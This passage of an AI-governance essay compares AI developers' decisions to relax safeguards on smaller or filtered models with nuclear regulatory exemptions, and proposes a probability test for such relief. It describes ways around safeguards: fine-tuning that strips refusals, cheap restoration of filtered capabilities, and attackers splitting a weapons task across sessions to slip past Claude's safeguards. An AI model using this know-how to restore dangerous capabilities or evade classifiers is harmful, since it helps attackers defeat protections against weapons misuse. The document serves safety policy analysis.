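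The AI Act has the closest parallel to an NRC exemption. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than a set amount of computing power. Under Article 52, the developer can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no such risk, and the European Commission decides. The developer could cite how it built the model. But while NuScale could ask for relief from one rule at a time, the Commission's decision covers the whole model, so one that has no knowledge of dangerous biology but is very good at hacking would presumably fail.

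### Anthropic's decisions on large and small models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 with only baseline protections. Under its policy at the time, a model could go without the stronger safeguards only if Anthropic made an affirmative case that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic could make that case for Sonnet 4 but was no longer comfortable making it for Opus 4.

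Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25%, and Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times that group's score. The ranges in the last column come from simple arithmetic and ignore any uncertainty in the 25%.

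| Model | Score | Ratio to internet-only group | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.1 |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold, but its range extends above it, while Sonnet 4's whole range lies below it. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned both models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 improved on earlier models too little to matter. Anthropic's decision thus resembles the NRC's advice to consider the whole range of uncertainty before dropping an accident from a zone calculation.

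Anthropic had loosened its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. That is a respectable argument about the safeguard's purpose, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it first had to meet it.

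OpenAI applied the same burden of proof in August 2026. After testing an upcoming model, Astra, for a few days, it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

By contrast, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model from October 2025, with baseline protections because it was less capable than the company's larger models. On one long virology task, its best score in five attempts was 0.76, just under the ASL-3 threshold of 0.8 and higher than Sonnet 4's score. Anthropic says that models with baseline protections contribute little catastrophic risk even if attackers have full access to them. This is the right claim to test because it does not depend on the model's refusals working.

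Haiku 4.5 was weak because it was small, and Anthropic did not present this as a designed inability. Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that in October 2026 it treated the next version, Claude Haiku 5.5, as meeting CB-1 and gave it the stronger protections. An assumption that small Claude models would stay safe enough for the baseline would therefore have been wrong within a year.

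Anthropic still gave Haiku 5.5 some relief. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, has broader safeguards that also limit access to biology research that could be used for good or harm. Haiku 5.5 and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 do not have them, because Anthropic estimates that both are well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons. Anthropic evaluated Haiku 5.5 only with automated tests, without trials involving human experts and participants. Such tests are enough to justify keeping a safeguard, since an error would only mean unnecessary protection, but they are weaker support for leaving one out. However, several more capable models had also stayed below CB-2. Haiku 5.5 beat two larger models at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it struggled to use the predictions to design new sequences.

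Each of these decisions covers a particular hazard and kind of attacker. Anthropic said that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Anthropic therefore aimed these models' safeguards mostly at novices, the group it had worried about in May 2025.

Weakness in biology is also poor evidence that a model is safe from other kinds of misuse. In cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the offenders used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos families. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, which they test-fired, apparently without success. They split the work across sessions so that no single conversation revealed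 its purpose, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. These cases show that a developer should not relax general monitoring because a model fails a virology test. They don't prove that the weaker models were more dangerous, since the number of people using each model also affects how often it is misused.

### OpenAI's open-weight release

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could then run them without OpenAI's classifiers, monitoring, customer checks or limits on fine-tuning, and OpenAI could not take them back. OpenAI had trained the models to refuse harmful requests, but users can fine-tune them to comply.

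OpenAI therefore tested how capable an attacker could make the larger model. In a process it calls malicious fine-tuning, it removed the model's refusals and trained it to do as well as possible on hacking challenges and, with web browsing, on hazardous biology tasks. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. In biology it was perhaps slightly better than the open models already available. Outside experts commented on the method, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached High.

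OpenAI's test is the best among the cases here because OpenAI assumed that the safeguards would fail and that someone would try to add the missing capability. The NRC's proposed siting test has the same strength because it is based on an unmitigated accident. But OpenAI's test measured only what one skilled team could do in 2025, and attackers can apply later methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist.

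OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, but it based its decision on the tests. There also seems to be no public case from 2026 of a developer dropping a safeguard because of data filtering or another design measure. Anthropic mentions data filtering when describing how it trained Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but it justifies their safeguards with test results and comparisons with other models.

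Developers have good reason to prefer measurements, because a filter that leaves the capability in place does little good. But a low score doesn't show why the model failed or whether it would fail again with better prompts or more training. NuScale had to give the NRC a physical reason why cooling would continue, along with tests and calculations. An AI developer that asked for relief based on a designed inability would likewise need to explain what the model lacks and how hard that would be to restore.

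### How the decisions compare with an NRC exemption

| | NuScale's power exemption | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who says what the safeguard is for | NRC staff, rule by rule | Anthropic, by type of attack | OpenAI, by type of severe harm |
| Who reviews the evidence | NRC staff and ACRS | Anthropic staff | OpenAI's internal committee, with outside comments on the tests |
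| Who decides | The NRC | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership |
| Written finding | Yes, by the regulator | Yes, by the developer | Yes, by the developer |
| What ends the relief | A design change that undermines the reasons for it | New evidence, if Anthropic acts on it | Nothing, once people have the weights |

The AI developers do fairly well at stating what their safeguards are for. In its February report, Anthropic lists eight ways an attacker might get sustained help from Claude, one of them redacted, and for most of the others it explains which safeguards should stop them. It also lists developments that would weaken its argument, such as a black market in jailbreaks or evidence that attackers need less time with a model than it assumed.

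Independent review is the largest gap. Under its current policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and also leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases. About once a year, a separate outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic can therefore decide that a small model needs fewer safeguards without any outsider agreeing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that the risk reports still rely largely on the company's own account. Under the Code, a company must give the EU's AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of the framework being confirmed, but does not have to wait for approval.

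Developers can also change safeguards more easily than a reactor owner, who needs NRC approval to weaken an emergency plan. Anthropic promises to keep to the safeguards it has described, or to track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later risk report. The Code is stricter about reassessment, requiring companies to review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think a model's capabilities have materially changed or its safeguards have become less effective.

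Fine-tuned versions of a model are a weak point because fine-tuning could affect a finding of low capability, much as a different valve could affect a US460's exemption. Most customers probably change little that matters, and Anthropic filters their training data. But it gives fine-tuned versions the same safety level as the original, and in February it described their capabilities as "presumably similar". Haiku 4.5 was the most capable model it offered for fine-tuning at the time.

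Reviewers also need to check that the safeguards a developer has kept are running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biology classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its February 2026 risk report listed the classifiers among the main protections. An outside reviewer who read only the written argument would probably have missed the gap, but could have found it by sending test prompts through each route into the models.

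## Working out how much relief a designed AI inability could justify

A developer that wanted to drop a safeguard because it had built a model without a certain capability would need to know how hard that capability is to restore, and what would still stop an attacker who had restored it. Since 2025 researchers have measured the difficulty of restoring capabilities fairly well, at least in small models, but they have much less evidence about what would stop an attacker afterward.

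### What filtering takes out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without texts about dangerous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. The researchers used a keyword search to flag suspicious documents. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training stage. In another, during the last stage of training, they checked the flagged documents with a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

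The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about biology relevant to weapons, they scored no better than guessing when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Always picking the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test scores 46%, against 25% for guessing, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

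Anthropic's experiment, published the same month, had a weaker result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on the harmless tests. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure from the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's margin over that baseline fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model kept two-thirds of its margin, so filtering reduced the ability but did not remove it.

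Chen and colleagues also found that the classifier best at recognising harmful text in their trial documents made the results slightly worse when they added it to the filter as a second check. A filter's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the capability has gone, so a developer has to test the finished model.

Finer filtering seems to work better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had more effect on larger models.

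Developers also filter training data for reasons unrelated to weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content from a language model's training data, with detection for individual harms planned for later. Beam's developers can truthfully say they filtered the data for safety, but this filtering does not support a claim of designed inability in biology.

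### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

A developer can also let a model learn the dangerous material, confine it to particular weights and then delete those weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. During training, articles labelled as biology could change only a small reserved set of weights, which the researchers later set to zero. The method works well despite labelling mistakes. In a smaller trial with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, whereas a filter would have let that text train the whole model.

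In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run yields several versions of the model, so a vetted virologist could use the virology module while everyone else gets a version without it. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off had nearly the same effect as filtering the training data.

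Both of these methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead started with three existing open models built from "experts", blocks of weights that each handle only some of the text. They added new experts, moved the dangerous knowledge into them, and then removed those experts. The score of one model, Qwen3.5, on a test of biology relevant to weapons fell from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting the experts back raised it to 80.8%. A developer using this method therefore has a compact file that restores the capability almost at once, and must guard it as closely as the weights of a dangerous model.

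### How a capability comes back

The easiest way around a designed inability is to give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each paired with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well on them. Search tools can supply such passages automatically. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, counts this as a limit on what any change to training can guarantee.

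It is less clear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use the same tool without the model. That argument is good for facts that someone can look up, but weaker for a model that can combine many sources and explain what went wrong in an experiment. An exam question doesn't measure that kind of help.

Attackers can also use fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models with those safeguards. They concede that this resistance is still limited in absolute terms, because an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

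Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, ran their own experiments on models that predict the properties of proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral tasks and had little effect on others. Further training restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

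Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make relearning harder. While training models on data without medical texts, they regularly added a step that pushed the model away from predicting such texts. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone. That was still only about 2 million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the tokens used to train the model.

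| Study | Removed subject | Parameters | Further training needed to match an unfiltered model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dangerous biology | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 254 million | 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens |
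| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Under $80 of computing |

These figures differ so widely partly because the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when a model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which is easier than answering questions about dangerous biology. So a developer can't apply a number from one study to another model.

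The studies also disagree about whether model size helps. As models got larger, the share of the original training that an attacker had to repeat rose in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models but fell in Rathi and Radford's language models.

For many attackers, the harder part may be finding the right text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues note that another team spent over $200,000 on a fairly harmless set of such texts and its accompanying test. But the difficulty depends on the subject, and most of the relevant protein data is already public.

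A capability can also return without an attacker. Jin and colleagues gave their models 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training that excluded the life sciences. A Qwen3.5 model from which they had removed the knowledge by unlearning, an older method, rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on the biology test. The version with removable experts rose only to 42.8%, but Intern-S2, another model with removable experts, rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. The results for removable experts don't show what would happen after release, because the researchers did this training with the experts in place and removed them afterwards, while an attacker would start from a model without them.

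All of these experiments used models far less capable than the best now available. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing material from the science it still knows, and the published results can't rule that out.

### A test for equal protection

Suppose a developer can choose between a capable model with full safeguards and a filtered model with fewer. Three probabilities decide which is safer against a determined attacker:

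- *s* is the chance that the full safeguards fail on the capable model.
- *q* is the chance that the attacker regains the capability the developer removed.
- *r* is the chance that the remaining safeguards fail once that has happened.

If *N* attackers try and each success does harm *H*, the expected harm is *N* × *s* × *H* for the capable model and *N* × *q* × *r* × *H* for the filtered one. With the number of attackers and the harm held equal, relief adds no risk if

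*q* × *r* ≤ *s*

The highest failure rate that the developer can accept in the remaining safeguards is therefore *s* / *q*. Take illustrative values of *s* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.10:

| What remains | *r* | *q* × *r* | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.10 | Fails, with five times the original risk |
| One layer that the attack leaves intact | 0.2 | 0.02 | Just passes |
| The same layer, weakened by the attack | 0.6 | 0.06 | Fails, with three times the original risk |

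In the last case, the developer has the same filter and second layer as in the case that passes, but whatever the attacker did to regain the capability also damaged the second layer.

O'Brien and colleagues found this pattern when they combined filtering with circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles how a model processes dangerous material. Circuit breaking stopped models from using supplied passages, which filtering could not keep out. But fine-tuning, even on ordinary encyclopedia text, quickly undoes circuit breaking, and no model they tested withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A developer who measured *r* on the model before fine-tuning would have got a reassuring figure that did not apply to the attack. NuScale faced the same difficulty when it multiplied two probabilities for its EDAS batteries and had to show that one event would not cause both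 failures.

So the developer should measure *r* on a model whose capability its own testers have already restored. The filtering method can also affect *r*. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, those whose training data had been filtered by removing individual tokens learned this better than unfiltered models did, while those whose data had been filtered by removing whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

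The estimate of *q* can mislead in the same way as an accident frequency, because much of the risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose a developer puts *q* at 0.02 and is 90% sure of it, but there is a 10% chance that the filter missed something important and the true figure is 0.8. The average is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098

This is almost five times the developer's estimate. With *s* = 0.02, the developer would think it could drop every other safeguard, but it would still need a layer that stops about four out of five attackers.

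A filtered model can also pass the test and still be too dangerous, because it only has to match *s*, which may itself be too high. Filtering the data and keeping every safeguard would normally be safer than either option in the comparison. Relief gives up some of the protection that the filter added, and the test only checks that the loss is no greater than what the filter added.

### A hosted model without fine-tuning or search

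When a model runs on the developer's computers and users can only type to it, an attacker has few ways to restore the missing ability. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have. The attacker has to find the missing material and paste it into the prompt, which would stop many of the novices whom current safeguards mainly target. Of the three forms of access, this one probably has the lowest *q*.

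The developer could reasonably relax the safeguards specific to the missing subject. It could narrow the misuse classifiers so that they check long pasted documents and stop blocking students' questions about viruses. It could also drop most customer checks for biology, which narrower classifiers would make largely unnecessary. Refusal training should stay because it takes little effort, and so should general monitoring, which covers other kinds of misuse.

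Protection of the weights should stay as well, because a thief can fine-tune a stolen copy. Suppose strong security gives a 2% chance of theft and weaker security a 30% chance. Under the same test, a thief's chance of restoring the capability would then have to be below 7%. That would be hard to show when the computing for fine-tuning costs less than $100, unless the developer had good evidence that the thief couldn't obtain the data.

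### A hosted model with fine-tuning or search

Fine-tuning lets a customer change the weights, though the developer can see the training data and refuse it. Screening will catch a customer who uploads texts about pathogens, but it is less reliable if the customer disguises them, and it can't catch a capability that comes back through training on harmless data. Maiwald and colleagues recovered part of their protein models' lost performance by training only on non-viral tasks, which their filter would have allowed.

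The classifiers should therefore stay on for fine-tuned versions of the model until the developer has retested those versions in the missing subject. A company that trains the model on its own insurance forms could then get the same relief as other customers, but one that trains it on biology papers should normally keep the full safeguards.

With search, the model can fetch the missing material, so *q* may be close to 1 for anything on the open web. Then *r* can hardly exceed *s*, and the remaining safeguards have to be about as strong as the full set. The developer should keep classifiers on the request, the retrieved text and the answer. More relief is possible if the developer controls what the model can find. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to databases of sensitive knowledge only when it serves trusted users. Untrusted users would get a model with neither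 the knowledge nor the database, so they could be treated much like users without search. Trusted users would need the same checks as before.

### Openly released weights

Once people can download a model, they can remove nearly every safeguard around it, so *r* is close to 1 and the test becomes *q* ≤ *s*. The relevant *q* is also much larger than one attacker's chance. Copies last indefinitely, and the first group to restore the capability can share the result. If 50 groups each have an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

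1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The result depends heavily on what the developer would otherwise do. If it would release the unfiltered weights, *s* is close to 1 and any filter is an improvement. O'Brien and colleagues had this setting in mind, and the case for filtering there is very strong. If the developer would instead keep a capable model on its own servers, *s* might be 0.02, and a filter that dozens of groups can attack for years is unlikely to match that.

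On present evidence, filtering alone doesn't justify releasing the weights of a model that would be dangerous if the filtered capability were restored. The developer should first have skilled testers try to restore that capability, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss, and should allow for better restoration methods later. It must also keep the filtered-out texts or deleted experts private. It can relax its monitoring and customer checks after release, but only because these don't work on downloaded copies.

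### One capability at a time

Each dangerous capability has its own *q*, *r* and *s*, and Roland and colleagues built separate modules because users need different combinations. A developer can remove a classifier that screens only for biological weapons when biology passes the test. Weight security and general monitoring guard against every dangerous capability, so the developer can relax them only when all of those capabilities pass.

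Filtering also works better for some capabilities than others. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training data, and doubt that it works for general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is probably somewhere in between, because much of it is ordinary programming skill. Jin and colleagues' models scored low on a multiple-choice test about cyberattacks, but that test measures what a model knows about hacking more than whether it can break into a computer. In one model, their procedure also cut the score on school maths problems from 71% to 54%, though further training reversed most of the loss.

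Filtering out dangerous knowledge also weakens a model's useful knowledge of related subjects. When Jin and colleagues removed dangerous biology, biology and health subjects accounted for more than half of the drop in score on a broad test of general knowledge, although they make up 15% of its questions. If a developer has to filter so widely that biologists stop using the model, it has replaced one problem with another.

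### Where the reactor comparison runs out

The NRC's 1 rem limit sets how large a dose calls for planning, but AI has no such figure. Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet links the scores of protein models to biological risk. A fall from 83% to 32% on a multiple-choice test also can't be converted into a number of attacks prevented. The *q* × *r* ≤ *s* test partly avoids this problem by comparing two models instead of measuring either against a fixed limit. But developers can't estimate *s* very precisely either, so the comparison may depend on two doubtful numbers.

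A reactor's source term is also bounded, because a module can't release more radioactive material than it contains. An AI model's size doesn't limit harm in the same way, because people can copy the model or its answers without using anything up, and an attacker can add knowledge that the developer left out.

The nearest equivalent to a bound is to assume that the attacker succeeds completely, setting both *q* and *r* to 1. The developer would test a version that has the capability and no safeguards. If even that version is acceptable, relief doesn't depend on estimating how hard the capability is to restore. This resembles the unmitigated accident in the NRC's siting proposal. Removable modules make the test easy, because the developer already has the complete model. A developer that filtered its data would have to train an unfiltered twin, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or restore the capability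 itself.

Attackers also learn and can choose the moment when a failure would do most harm, whereas valve failures aren't deliberate. The value of *q* can rise after the developer has measured it, as fine-tuning gets cheaper and people share better data. Relief for a hosted model should therefore expire on a set date unless the developer repeats the tests, but an expiry date would achieve nothing for released weights.

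A later change by the developer can have the same effect. For example, a developer that adds web search to a filtered model needs a new justification even though the weights stay the same, much as NuScale would need one for its exemption if it changed a valve. The problem resembles boron dilution, in which a plant could pass its 72-hour analysis and then become hazardous during the recovery.

### How generous to be

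The first argument for generous relief is that classifiers take computing power and sometimes block legitimate scientists, while filtering adds little expense for a developer that is training a new model anyway. Roland and colleagues also offered five different combinations of capabilities with a fifth of the training compute that separate filtered models would need.

Open research is another reason. O'Brien and colleagues value open models because outsiders can study and improve them, and because they keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. Safeguards that run on a company's servers can't protect such models. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, argues that refusal training can't either, since bad actors can easily remove it, and presents filtering as a way to keep unsafe knowledge out of the model. Jin and colleagues come closest to claiming relief, describing a model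 without its dangerous experts as suitable for public release.

Relief would also reward safer design. If a filtered model needs the same safeguards as an unfiltered one, the developer pays for the filter, may lose some performance, and gets little in return. NuScale had a commercial reason to make its cooling passive because it could then leave out expensive equipment.

Many of the same researchers also argue for caution. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone isn't a robust safeguard, and that it may also be necessary to control access to the models or the data. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to fail when someone supplies the missing information in a prompt, and recommend it as one layer among several. O'Brien and colleagues also argue for layers, and none of them proposes removing safeguards from hosted models in exchange for filtering.

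Their caution is justified because the independent layers matter most when the estimate of *q* is wrong. A developer that drops its classifiers because of a filter has only the filter left, and may learn that the filter has failed only after someone has misused the model. The developer can then turn the classifiers back on if it hosts the model, but not if it has released the weights, and turning them back on won't undo the harm.

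The incentive argument justifies some relief, but it doesn't require the largest kind. A developer could start with a hosted model that has no search or fine-tuning, narrow the biology classifiers for some users, and keep running the full classifiers on the same conversations without letting them block responses. If the full classifiers flagged users who were getting real help with weapons, the developer would know that *q* was higher than it had thought and could restore the blocks the same day.
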